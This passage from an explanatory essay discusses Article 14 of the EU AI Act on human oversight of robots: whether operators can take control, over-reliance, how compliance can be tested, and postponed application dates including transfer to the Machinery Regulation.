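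Beyerer says that humans must always be able to take control if they consider it necessary. Article 14 requires less, since an overseer who can stop a robot but not steer it could satisfy the article. Taking control is also not always possible in practice. The same interview describes places where communication is impossible or too slow for a timely response, and there people can exercise control only through the limits they set in advance.

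*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* criticises Article 14 of the Act for ignoring that people trust a system more, and are less likely to notice its failures, the more accurate it is. This criticism goes too far, because Article 14 explicitly mentions over-reliance. But people who are aware of over-reliance can still be prone to it, and the article doesn't specify how quickly or how well a person must be able to take over.

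Compliance will therefore be hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists with more expensive experiments involving human overseers. Experiments are needed to find out whether an operator at the end of a long shift would notice a problem and press the stop button in time, because a checklist can only confirm that the robot has the button.

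None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components of the electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I.

Most robots count as machinery, and under the amendment Article 14 will not apply to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must amend the EU's Machinery Regulation to include requirements that reflect Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine.

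The AI Act generally exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. It is less clear when a newly trained policy counts as such a change. Under the Act, a learning system that requires a conformity assessment doesn't need a new one for changes that the developer planned in advance and included in the first assessment. An update could therefore require no new assessment and still change which tasks an operator can safely leave to the robot.
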